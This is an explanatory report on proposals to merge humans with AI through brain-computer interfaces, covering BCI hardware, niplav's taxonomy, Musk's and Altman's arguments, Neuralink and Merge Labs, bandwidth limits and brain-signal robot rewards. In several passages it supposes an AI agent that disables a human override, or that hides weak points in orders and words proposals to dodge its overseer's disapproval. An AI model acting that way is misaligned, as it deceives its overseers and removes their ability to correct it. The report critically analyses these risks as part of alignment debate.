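# Ways of merging humans with AI systems through brain-computer interfaces

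## What merging could mean: human values, thinking or actions inside an AI system

"Merging" with artificial intelligence (AI) is the idea that people and AI systems could join so closely that they work as one, usually through a device that links the brain to a computer. Elon Musk, a founder of the implant company Neuralink, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, have argued for it as a way to live safely alongside advanced AI. The argument is that people who are part of the AI need not fear that it will rule them. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced a seed investment in a laboratory with the mission of "bridging biological and artificial intelligence".

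People use the word "merging" loosely. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix told the TED conference in 2026 that "the merger of humans and AI" was close, according to an article that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reprinted in part. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wants to merge the smartphone with the brain, Fortune (2026) reported in September. When an interviewer asked the Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak whether people would one day merge with AI, he replied that one has to "be specific about what that means" (transcript, *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)*). Being specific requires some knowledge of what a brain interface can carry and what it could connect to inside an AI system.

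### What a brain-computer interface carries

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity for a computer to use, stimulates the brain, or does both. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) describes it as direct communication between the brain and external computers. Most current uses are medical.

Three common ways of recording brain activity need no surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity at the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light into the head to measure oxygen in the blood, which rises where neurons are active. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) also measures blood oxygen, using a hospital scanner. All three are imprecise, because scalp, fat and skull lie between the sensor and the neurons, or because blood responds slowly. fMRI has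 a resolution of about a millimetre and a second, according to the *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the write-up of a meeting on whether brain technology could help make AI safe. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons.

To record single neurons, surgeons have to push electrodes into the brain, because electrodes on its surface mix signals from across a few millimetres of tissue. Implants carry the risks of surgery, and the body may eventually reject them. They also record very little of the brain. A commenter on the workshop's write-up says current devices have hundreds to thousands of channels, while a human brain has some 100 billion neurons. The commenter also cites an estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. At that rate, even from a generous start of 10,000 neurons,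 it would take over 170 years to cover a whole human brain. (The comment gives the year 2104, which its own figures do not support.) Implants also damage the brain. A Utah array, a small bed of needles common in research, destroys about 200 neurons for each one it records. Still, implants are leaving the laboratory. China's regulator cleared an invasive BCI for clinical use in March 2026, which *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (Alexander and Chu, 2026) reports was a world first.

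A decoder is a trained model that turns recorded brain activity into an estimate, such as "satisfied" or "move left". To build one for satisfaction, a researcher might show a volunteer several hundred pictures, record the brain's response to each, and ask the volunteer to rate it. A learning algorithm then adjusts the decoder until its estimates match the ratings. After the researcher has tested it on recordings not used in training, the decoder can estimate satisfaction from brain activity alone. Speech decoders are trained to match words instead of ratings. In a 2025 Stanford demonstration, described in News Ghana's *AI Systems Are Getting Closer to Decoding Human Thought*, a paralysed woman imagined speaking and the system turned signals from her motor cortex into text. The essay *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) attributes a breakthrough in restoring movement to a leg more to this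 kind of software than to better electrodes.

So the AI system receives only the decoder's guess at the thought or feeling. *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a study of safety checks for such models, points out that EEG decoders can "optimize proxies", meaning that they track something that merely tends to accompany what the designers wanted. A decoder meant to detect satisfaction might instead track attention or the muscles of a smile.

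Everything so far concerns read access, where the interface only records brain activity. With write access, it can also change that activity, for example by electrical stimulation. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes systems that do both in a loop, so that brain and AI continually influence each other, and warns that such an AI could steer its user without the user noticing. Read access is enough for a person to feed something into an AI system, but the AI needs write access to become part of the person's own thinking through the implant.

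### The parts of an AI agent, and where a person would fit

An AI agent is a program that takes actions towards a goal over many steps. The textbook version has four parts. To see what each one does, suppose a hospital's purchasing department uses an agent to restock surgical gloves. A cheap supplier charges $8,000 and a dependable one charges $11,000.

The *reward function* is the rule that scores outcomes. Here it subtracts the price and, if the gloves come late and operations have to wait, another $50,000. The *model of the world* predicts what each action leads to; it puts the chance of a late delivery at 10% for the cheap supplier and 1% for the dependable one. The *planner* runs each possible order through the model and adds up the expected score:

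- cheap supplier: −8,000 − (0.10 × 50,000) = −13,000
- dependable supplier: −11,000 − (0.01 × 50,000) = −11,500

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation. Here, the rule is to place the order with the best expected score, so the agent buys from the dependable supplier.

A person could take part at any of these points. A head nurse could set the $50,000 by judging how bad a postponed operation is. If she chose $20,000 instead, the scores would become −10,000 and −11,200, and the agent would switch to the cheap supplier even though nothing about the suppliers had changed. A buyer who has dealt with both firms for years could estimate the 10% and the 1%. Someone else could do the planner's long-range work, deciding that the hospital should hold three months' stock, and leave the weekly orders to the machine. Or a manager could cancel the order as it goes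 out, without changing anything inside the agent.

Real AI systems separate values, thinking and actions less clearly. Many current agents run on large language models, and nobody can isolate and remove the part of such a model that plans. A reward function, too, is often used only during training, to shape the policy. A brain signal that serves as reward may therefore influence a system only during training, or it may continue to steer the system for as long as the person stays connected.

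### Input of values, cognition and policies

The pseudonymous writer niplav posted the essay *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* in August 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum with a long tradition of argument about AI risk. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit what the humans concerned want. The essay distinguishes three things that a connected human might supply to an AI system: values, thinking or actions.

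The most straightforward option is for the human to supply the values. The AI presents a set of outcomes, the person signals how desirable each one is, and the AI searches for the ways most likely to reach the best-rated outcomes. A more ambitious version would find the part of the brain that holds a person's values and use it directly. niplav doubts that this is possible, because the brain probably doesn't keep what it values for its own sake separate from what it values as a means, or from its rules for acting, in any form that an AI system could use.

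With input of cognition, the designers identify the parts of the AI most likely to produce misaligned behaviour and replace them with human thinking. niplav's first candidate is long-term planning, so the AI would plan only for the short term. The second is modelling people and societies, in case humanity decides that AI systems should not learn to predict humans. The purchasing agent would then be unable to predict how a sales representative responds to pressure, and would have to ask the buyer.

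With input of policies, the person can overwrite the agent's choice, as a manager might cancel an order, or the agent draws its choices from some part of the brain. niplav includes this "as a matter of completeness" and expects trouble from it, since an agent trying to get the highest score has a reason to disable the override.

niplav is frank about the essay's limits. The author is neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, claims to know very little about BCIs, and assumes throughout that the AI is a maximizer, an agent that picks whatever action it expects to score highest on its goal. The three categories survive without that assumption, since they only name what the human supplies. Much of niplav's pessimism does not. An AI without a fixed goal to maximize has no obvious motive for pushing the human out, and whether today's language models have such a goal is a matter of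 dispute.

All three inputs also go from the person to the machine, whereas much popular talk of merging describes the reverse. In a 2017 article on Neuralink, the blogger Tim Urban imagined an AI that would feel as much a part of its owner as hunger does. niplav found that passage unclear about the mechanism, and noted that it might describe human thinking going into AI systems, AI thinking going into humans, or simply enhancement of the human.

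### Two other maps of the same ground

A few months later, Robert Long's *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment* (2021) used a different division, taken from an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg. Under *enhancement*, BCIs make people more intelligent. Under *merge*, humans and AI combine in some more radical sense. Long admitted he could not define this sense precisely and described the idea as quite unpopular among AI safety researchers. Under *alignment aid*, brain recordings provide better data for the alignment techniques that researchers use anyway.

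The two schemes can classify the same case differently. A head nurse whose brain signals are used to score the hospital's orders is a merged human in niplav's scheme but an alignment aid in Long's. Long's distinction is useful in practice because his categories require different hardware. He thinks enhancement and merging need both read and write access, as well as breakthroughs in implants, while alignment aid needs only read access and might work with devices outside the skull.

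The January 2023 workshop considered a wider range of approaches. In two hours, sixteen technical researchers and specialists listed ways neurotechnology might help with alignment and grouped them into six clusters. The last column of the table below shows this report's judgement of where each cluster fits in niplav's scheme.

| Cluster | An example from the workshop | Closest of niplav's inputs |
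|---|---|---|
| BCIs to extract human knowledge | Train a model on a large body of brain recordings with labels for traits and values | Values, by way of training data |
| Neurotechnology to enhance humans | Brain-to-brain communication between AI researchers | None; the AI stays separate |
| Understanding how humans form values | Look for innate structures behind moral reasoning and build something similar into an AI | None; the AI gets a copy of a mechanism |
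| Cyborgism | Interleave human and AI thinking | Cognition |
| Whole brain emulation | Simulate a human brain on a computer, values included | All three, but without a living person |
| BCIs to create a reward signal | Let an AI test people's brain responses to actions it might take | Values |

Nothing in the list covers input of policies, which is odd, since controlling a machine with brain signals is the oldest use of BCIs. Participants also ranked the clusters, and judged that the approaches that could help alignment most were the least feasible and would take the longest to arrive. That ranking deserves little weight, because people chose their own discussion groups, nobody joined the group on cost, and the organisers filled in the cost rankings themselves.

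### Whether anyone has since explained merging

niplav reported finding no public explanation of what it would mean for humans to merge with AI systems, after what the essay calls a cursory search and some questions on forums. Taken literally the claim was too strong. Kennedy (2014), in *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"*, had already argued for a hybrid of human brain and AI components. A reader replied to niplav with an extract from a 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, which considers an artificial extension of the brain that uses the brain's own architecture and integrates with it gradually. Its owner might keep roughly human values. That is at least a mechanism, though it describes a growing person and leaves open how anyone would join up with an AI that a company has already built.

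Since then, writers have argued for merging more than they have described it in detail. Long hoped to clarify the merge proposals in later work, but *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) still found few detailed models that consider the limits of augmentation from the standpoint of alignment. Its own model compares ways of adding capacity to a person, using either BCIs or lab-grown brain tissue. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want designers to treat human and AI as a single cognitive system. They propose measuring how tightly the two are coupled by the mutual information between their decisions, meaning how much knowing one side's choices helps predict the other's. But they have in mind coupling through everyday use of AI assistants, and they mention BCIs only in passing.

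Estep (2026) makes the most direct recent case for merging in *Instrumental succession*. Estep recommends merger as a hedge against both human extinction and human irrelevance, and argues that it is already under way because language models learn human values and concepts from human writing. By that definition, a person can merge with AI without using a computer. For the next stage, Estep suggests asking AI systems to design the technology. None of these works specifies which brain signals would go to which part of an AI system, or explains why the result would be safe, so niplav's complaint still seems to hold as of October 2026.

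### Three questions for any proposal

Because the word "merging" tells us so little about an arrangement, each one needs to be examined separately, mainly by asking three questions. For example, a hospital purchasing manager might wear an EEG cap while she reads the orders that the hospital's AI agent proposes. A decoder estimates her displeasure, and the agent learns to avoid orders that displease her.

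In this example, the interface passes the agent one number per order. The agent cannot tell from that number whether the user disliked the price, the supplier or something unrelated to the order.

According to niplav, most merging proposals amount to faster interaction, since a person at a keyboard can likely do everything that a person with a BCI can. Speed alone helps little, because if the link makes human supervisors twice as fast, the advantage is gone once the AI is twice as capable. Long allows that brain data could also reveal reactions that people would not or could not report, but he leaves open whether decoded feelings would be more useful than a rating from 1 to 10. The cap saves the manager a click, but it is worth using only if it picks up doubts that she would have failed to type.

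The arrangement may not help if the AI's goals differ from the human's. In a comment that the same reader quoted to niplav, the researcher Carl Shulman called it dubious to create aligned AI through BCIs, because the plan needs an aligned AI to link with in the first place. For example, the purchasing agent can lower the manager's displeasure either by buying well or by wording its proposals so that nothing in them catches her eye, and her brain signals would look the same either way.

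## Neuralink and Merge Labs: what the companies' founders propose

Musk and Altman have done the most to popularise merging. Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016, and Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a laboratory that OpenAI has invested in. Both argued for merging in general terms years before Neuralink put its first device in a human brain.

### Musk's argument: a faster link to machines people already have

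Musk set out his argument in September 2016, when Altman (2016), in *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, interviewed him for Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman then headed. It has four steps:

1. People already have a digital extension of themselves, made up of their email, phones, computers and applications. Musk calls it a "tertiary" self because it comes after two layers of the brain: the limbic system, which he associates with instinct, and the cortex, which does the thinking.
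2. The link between the cortex and this extension is very slow.
3. A fast enough brain interface would join the two, and the person would become an "AI human symbiote".
4. If everyone who wants such a link can have it, nobody needs to fear a dictator AI, "because we are the AI, collectively". That solves the control problem, the problem of how people keep power over AI systems more capable than they are.

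Musk doesn't explain why a faster link would put the person in charge. The speed of a link determines how much information passes, but it doesn't determine whose goals the combined system pursues. A phone has no goals of its own, so its owner stays in control however fast the connection gets. The AI that people worry about would have goals, but Musk treats it like a better phone. Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has learned to win the manager's approval by hiding the weak points of an order. With an implant, the manager might approve a hundred orders in the time she used to need for ten, but the agent would still be hiding the weak points.

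Musk fills the gap with an analogy. The cortex and the limbic system occasionally disagree, he said, but they work well together, and he had never met anyone who wanted to get rid of either. AI would join them on the same terms. niplav calls the comparison leaky, since the limbic system does not relate to the cortex as a more intelligent agent with different goals would. The two also evolved together and share one body, so neither can outlive the other, whereas an AI on a company's servers would carry on after its user died. What we would need to know is whether the AI would want to get rid of the human, and people's contentment with their own brains tells us nothing about that. (Tim Urban's version, in which the AI would simply be "me", depends on write access.)

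The argument is stronger when the danger is people misusing AI. Musk told Altman that his main concern was that someone would misuse a powerful AI, or steal it and misuse it, rather than that the AI would immediately develop a will of its own. In 2018, in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he similarly described the aim as a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on digital intelligence, and he expected the technology to take about a decade. Spreading AI widely could plausibly help against a human dictator with an AI, but people could have wide access to AI through keyboards, without implants. An implant might even weaken the case, because a user whose implant connects to a model on a company's servers depends on that company for both the implant and the model.

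### Altman's argument: one team instead of two species

In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman argues from conflict rather than bandwidth. He says two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, in this case to be the dominant species "on the planet and beyond". Altman thinks superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He concludes that everyone should want a single team "where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", and that a merge is probably the best case. Otherwise, he guesses, humans will be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

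Altman also never explains how merging would make humans and AI care about one another. Connecting an AI to a human brain gives it no reason to stop wanting to dominate, and if it never wanted to, the conflict that merging was supposed to prevent would not arise. One could answer that merging would give humans and AI common interests, but that would require the AI to do badly whenever the human does, and the essay doesn't describe how to arrange this.

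Altman believes the merge has already begun, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. He admits that he was extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. If these are examples of an early merge, they weaken his case, because the people in them do not clearly have control.

Altman also defines "merge" very broadly. It could mean plugging electrodes into our brains, he writes, "or we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". By that standard, anyone deeply attached to a chatbot has already merged. The friendship passes human values into the AI only if the chatbot remembers the conversations or its maker trains on them, while the chatbot can influence the person from the first conversation. Unlike Musk, Altman does not assume that the bandwidth of the connection is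 what matters. But his definition gives no reason to build an implant, since a friendship with a chatbot also counts as a merge.

### What Neuralink has shown

Neuralink implanted its first device in January 2024, in Noland Arbaugh, who has quadriplegia. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain, and an implant in the skull sends the signals wirelessly to a computer. The threads partly pulled out of Arbaugh's brain. Neuralink's own January 2026 review, *Two Years of Telepathy*, summarised in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), reports that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants, after the company changed its methods. Neuralink claims that the device has caused no serious adverse effects.

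Neuralink counted 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 in November. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it to start a trial named LINK for people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). LINK is a pivotal trial, a late-stage study meant to supply the evidence for approval. The implant is still experimental (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink's announcement did not give the number of participants or the length of the trial.

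Neuralink reports its users' speed in bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. To measure a cursor's bit rate, researchers usually ask the user to click one square after another in a grid. Choosing one of 900 squares conveys about 9.8 bits, because 2 to the power of 9.8 is roughly 900. A user who clicks one correct square every second therefore communicates at about 9.8 bits per second.

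Able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second, according to the company's figures. Tesla Mag reports that several participants have reached that range and that one of them, Nick, exceeded 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants have exceeded the range. Others have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, with a letter assigned to each of ten fingers. Nick has also used his implant to feed himself with a robot arm.

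These results are remarkable for a paralysed person, but they are about what an able-bodied person gets from a ten-dollar mouse. The implant records activity in the motor cortex, the brain area that controls movement, and transmits the movement the user intends. No participant has used it to give an AI system values or plans in a way that someone with a mouse could not.

In 2024, Musk forecast on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*) that the speed would rise to 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. A megabit per second is about 100,000 times the speed Nick achieved.

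### What Merge Labs has announced

Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve. It has so far published plans but no working device. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* quotes a company post about the goal of building devices that are far gentler on the body than today's BCIs, while reaching more of the brain and carrying more information, both "by several orders of magnitude".

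Merge Labs' plan relies on ultrasound, as its founders explained in Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*. Electrodes detect only the neurons near them, and the most aggressive current devices go a few millimetres deep. Ultrasound can reach many centimetres into the brain and, according to co-founder Sumner Norman, still distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of brain tissue that size holds tens of neurons, so ultrasound alone would not pick out single cells.

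To get a better signal, Merge wants to put proteins into neurons. These proteins would change with the cell's activity in a way ultrasound can detect. Co-founder Mikhail Shapiro, a professor at Caltech, developed many of these techniques. He says ultrasound could alter brain activity as well as record it. The device might at first sit on the membrane around the brain, and perhaps one day outside the head.

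Merge won't say how it would get the proteins into the brain, though Core Memory presumes it would use gene therapy. No existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Merge co-founder Alex Blania expects the work to take many years and says there is "a lot of scientific risk".

OpenAI's reasons for investing have little to do with Altman's 2017 essay. In its announcement, OpenAI describes BCIs as a "natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI" and says that technology becomes more useful whenever people gain a more direct way to express what they want. It uses the word "safe" once, about the device, and does not claim that the investment would help people keep control of AI. Blania gave Core Memory a different reason, that an interface would make very capable AI meaningful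 to people by widening their experience. These are ordinary and perhaps good reasons to build a product, but they don't address the conflict between species that Altman's essay discusses.

In its announcement, OpenAI says it expects high-bandwidth interfaces to benefit from AI "operating systems" that interpret the user's intent from limited and noisy signals. An AI between the user and the computer would therefore decide what the user meant. If its goals differed from the user's, the user would have trouble correcting it, because the corrections would pass through it too.

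### Whether the link is the bottleneck

Both companies want more bandwidth, and Musk's argument depends on it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already questioned its value in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), an influential book on the risks of advanced AI. He raised several objections:

- Brain surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding. A severely disabled patient may accept them, but a healthy person has little reason to.
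- Healthy people can get most of the benefits by using computers outside their bodies. The eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them.
- Thinking is limited by how fast the brain can extract meaning from data. Extra data would not help unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that interpret it, which is most of the brain. A replacement for most of the brain would be an artificial intelligence in its own right, and it could run just as well outside the skull.
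- Brains have no common format for thoughts. Each stores complex ideas in its own way, so a device could not simply copy them from one brain to another or to a computer.

Bostrom considered whether a brain might overcome the last problem by learning, over time, to work with a permanent implant. Neuralink's users are a modest example. They begin by trying to move a hand, and after some minutes they just move the cursor. But learning to control a cursor is much simpler than learning to exchange ideas with a machine.

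niplav notes that the chapter asks whether BCIs could produce superintelligence and leaves open whether the result would be aligned. So Bostrom's objections do not show that merging would be unsafe. They make it doubtful that a faster link would do what Musk wants it to, especially when information flows into the brain. Musk complains just as much about the flow out of it, and here there is more recent evidence.

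Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimated in *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, a skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. The senses take in roughly a billion bits per second.

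To separate the speed of thought from the speed of fingers, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that require no movement. Before a blindfolded competitor solves a Rubik's cube, he looks at it and memorises its arrangement. There are about 43 quintillion possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder did this in about 5.5 seconds without using his hands, a rate of about 12 bits per second. If the limit lies in the thinking, an implant that bypasses the hands will not remove it. Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggested that he could use a telephone instead.

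In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected that the estimate counts deliberate choices and leaves out most of what the nervous system does. Someone who stands and pours coffee constantly adjusts dozens of muscles in response to touch, balance and sight, without thinking about it. Counting those adjustments would give a much higher rate.

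The result also depends on how one measures predictability. In *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. They predicted each syllable from only the one before it. A listener who knows the whole conversation can predict more, and so learns less from each syllable.

| Activity | Bits per second |
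|---|---|
| Typing through a Neuralink implant, 40 words a minute at one bit per character | about 3 |
| Using a mouse | 8–10 |
| Skilled typing, 120 words a minute | about 10 |
| Fastest reported Neuralink cursor | over 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | about 12 |
| Speech, by Coupé and colleagues' method | about 39 |
| Musk's forecast for around 2029 | perhaps 1,000,000 |

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski seem right about the brain as a whole, and their point matters for robot limbs, where a decoder could use all those small adjustments. It matters less for merging as a safety measure. A person supervising an AI has to understand a proposal, judge it and object if necessary. These are the slow, deliberate acts that Zheng and Meister measured, and a detailed record of how she keeps her balance would not help with them.

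Long offers a better defence of bandwidth, arguing that brain data could reveal reactions people do not report. Zheng and Meister's figure does not limit how many of these reactions an implant could detect. But the companies measure their progress by the speed of deliberate commands, and extra recordings are useful only if a decoder can interpret them.

The investment firm Social Capital argues that people need an upgrade because the brain takes in a billion bits per second but puts out only ten, which it compares to having fibre-optic internet and replying through a 1990s dial-up modem. The ten-bit figure alone doesn't settle whether they do. The conclusion follows if the limit lies in the brain's output channel, but Zheng and Meister's evidence suggests that thinking itself is slow as well.

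### Whether merging is only faster interaction

Even if engineers made the human link ten times faster, niplav's objection, that someone with a keyboard could do the same things more slowly, would still apply. If people have no method of supervision that works, doing the same thing faster won't help much.

The best reply is that speed can determine which kinds of supervision are possible. niplav grants that a large enough difference in quantity can become a difference in kind, and suggests that a connected person might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice undesirable thoughts, including attempts at concealment. Suppose the purchasing agent sends each order two seconds after it finishes reasoning. A manager who needs ten seconds to register an objection would be too late to stop the order, but a tenfold speed-up would let her object in one second and stop it.

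The difference lasts only while the agent stays the same. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that an AI system completes at a given rate of success. Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that this length doubles roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, gave a similar figure of 4.2 months for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. If we take task length as a rough stand-in for the amount of AI work that a person has to supervise, we can calculate how long a tenfold faster link keeps its advantage:

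- The number of doublings in a tenfold increase is log₂ 10, or about 3.32.
- At four months each, 3.32 doublings take about 13.3 months.

After about 13 months, the supervisor would therefore be back where she started. If the trend continued, which is not guaranteed, it would cancel even the gain from Musk's megabit, 100,000 times over today's implants, in about five and a half years.

This calculation overstates the implant's benefit because it assumes that all of a supervisor's work gets ten times faster. Supervisors spend most of their time reading and thinking. Suppose that out of every 100 minutes, the purchasing manager spends 90 understanding the agent's proposals and 10 entering her replies. A link ten times faster cuts the 10 minutes to 1, so the job takes 91 minutes and she works about 1.1 times as fast. AI progress at the same rate would cancel that gain in a little over two weeks.

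Task length is a poor measure of how much supervision an AI needs, however. A person may be able to test a week of an agent's programming in ten minutes, but could need days to find a flaw deliberately hidden in an hour's work. A company can also run a thousand copies of an agent, which gives the supervisor a thousand times as much to check without making any task longer. But more reliable systems may need fewer checks, and other AI systems can help with them. The 13 months could therefore be too long or too short. The calculation still shows why a one-off improvement in human speed is a weak defence against something that keeps doubling. The human supervisor would also become the slowest part of the system, which gives an operator in a hurry a reason to leave her out.

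niplav adds that fast supervision should be a second safeguard. The first should be an AI that tolerates being supervised, and most arguments for BCIs assume an AI that isn't aligned. This seems a fair criticism of Musk, who offers the link as the whole solution. It is less damaging to someone who wants a BCI as one tool among several and would settle for a year's advantage, since a year might be enough to find a better method.

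### Who else would get the implants, and what else the effort could buy

If implants made people think or work faster, the researchers who make AI more powerful would use them too. niplav expects no net benefit from this speedup unless BCIs also make people wiser, by which niplav means something like better able to notice that their work is dangerous. Intelligence alone may not produce wisdom, since many of the people building risky systems are already very intelligent. But niplav allows that people may come to worry about AI risk simply by encountering the arguments and having time to think them through, in which case faster thinking would help.

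One way around the problem would be for a company that cared about alignment to gain a strong lead in BCIs and supply them only to safety researchers. niplav thinks the technology might then make a decisive difference. But neither founder's plan allows this. Musk's argument works only if everyone who wants an implant can have one, and Shapiro wants Merge's technology to be usable "by as many people as possible". Safety researchers might get a few years' head start by accident, but neither company has offered them one.

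niplav argues that an alignment proposal should be more promising than interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which looks likely to help in many scenarios and has room for many more researchers. niplav suspects that BCIs, even if useful, do not meet that standard. Collecting the arguments still made niplav somewhat more favourable to BCIs and raised their estimate of the value of BCI research by a factor of about 1.5, though niplav had not thought much about that number.

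The comparison matters more for some people than for others. A young researcher who wants to make AI safer can't spend the same years on both ultrasound and interpretability. Bain Capital, however, probably wouldn't have given its share of Merge's $252 million to alignment research, and patients may benefit from the devices whatever happens with AI. OpenAI does alignment research itself and could have spent its share on that instead.

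## Robots trained on the error signals of a watching brain

For about a decade, robotics researchers have been trying, on a small scale, to do something like giving an AI system a person's values. They record a person's brain while the person watches a robot work, and use the recording to reward or penalise what the robot does. This is the most developed experimental way of inputting values, although the values are mostly limited to whether an arm moved the right way. Neither Neuralink nor Merge Labs has announced a device that gives an AI system a person's values.

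### From a brain response to a reward

The experiments rely on the error-related potential (ErrP), an electrical brain response that appears when a person perceives an error, including one made by a machine. The response is involuntary, so the person does not have to press or say anything. Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (*Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, 2023) recorded it in 16 volunteers who watched a simulated robot arm carry a block. The brain's responses to right and wrong movements began to differ about 200 milliseconds after the arm moved, and a second difference followed at about 500 milliseconds.

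A training loop that uses this signal works as follows:

1. The robot, or a simulation of one, takes a step while a person watches.
2. An EEG cap records the next second or so of brain activity.
3. A decoder estimates *p*, the probability that the person perceived an error.
4. The program turns *p* into a small reward or penalty, for example 0.5 − *p*.
5. It multiplies this number by a weight, alpha (α), and adds it to the task reward, which the robot earns for finishing the job and loses for collisions.

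The total is then:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

With α at 0.3, a step that almost certainly looked wrong to the person (*p* = 0.9) lowers the robot's reward by 0.12, and a step that probably looked fine (*p* = 0.2) raises it by 0.09. When the decoder can't tell which it was (*p* = 0.5), the person's reaction doesn't change the reward.

The brain signal is useful because task rewards are often sparse. A robot arm that gets a reward only when it sets a can down in the right place may take thousands of steps to succeed once, and until then it has almost nothing to learn from. Programmers can write a dense reward, which scores every step, for instance by how close the arm is to the goal. But that takes expert knowledge and a lot of tuning, and they have to redo it for each new task. A person watching the arm can react to every step without writing any code.

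### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a robot arm takes 1,000 steps, 100 of them errors, and the person watching notices every error. A decoder that is right about 75% of the time on both errors and correct steps would catch about 75 errors, but it would also mistake about 225 correct steps for errors.

| | Errors | Correct steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder flags an error | 75 | 225 | 300 |
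| Decoder flags nothing | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Only 75 of the 300 flagged steps, or 25%, are real errors. Three quarters of the errors are flagged, compared with a quarter of the correct steps, but correct steps are nine times as common as errors, so most flagged steps are correct.

The share of false alarms depends on how often the robot makes errors. If half its steps are errors, 75% of the decoder's flags are right. If only 1% are errors, fewer than 3% of the same decoder's flags are right. So the flags become less reliable as the robot improves.

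False alarms do the most harm in a system that acts on a single flag, for example by stopping the arm. A learning algorithm tolerates them better because it averages over many steps. If each flag subtracts one point, the robot loses an average of 0.75 points for an error and 0.25 for a correct step, so with enough repetition it can still learn to tell them apart. But averaging only removes random mistakes. If the decoder regularly mistakes a fast but harmless swing of the arm for an error, more data will only strengthen the robot's tendency to avoid fast swings.

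A flag also discards the decoder's confidence. Estimates of 0.55 and 0.95 would produce the same flag, but the formula above gives the robot penalties of 0.05 and 0.45 before weighting. The main reason to give the learning algorithm probabilities instead of flags is that doubtful estimates then do little harm.

However, the probabilities have to match how often the robot makes errors. Suppose a decoder trained on recordings in which half the steps were errors gives a new step a 0.75 probability of being an error. If only 10% of the robot's steps are now errors, the correct probability is 0.25, for the same reason that only a quarter of the flags in the table are right. The formula would penalise the step by 0.25 when it should reward it by 0.25. Designers can correct for this, but they need to know the robot's current error rate.

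### Experiments with live brain signals

The method has worked with people watching live. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, had seven people watch a simulated robot learn to recognise human gestures and match each one with the right action. Their decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct steps, was 91%. This was high enough for the robot to learn both tasks at once from ErrPs, and the team then tested the method with a real robot. But if such a decoder were 91% accurate on both kinds of step and 10% of steps were errors, only about 53% of the steps it flagged as errors would be errors.

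Live decoding can also perform poorly. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, a robot chose where to sort an object and changed its choice when the decoder detected an error signal. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that live performance was around chance. When the researchers trained and tested the decoder on the saved recordings, it did better than chance on average. Good results on recordings therefore do not guarantee that a system will work live.

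*Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a review, describes a system that learned to recognise when people wanted to open or close a hand, using only their error signals as feedback. Over four sessions, its accuracy rose from chance towards that of the error decoder, which was 68.8% for able-bodied people and 64.2% for people with spinal cord injuries.

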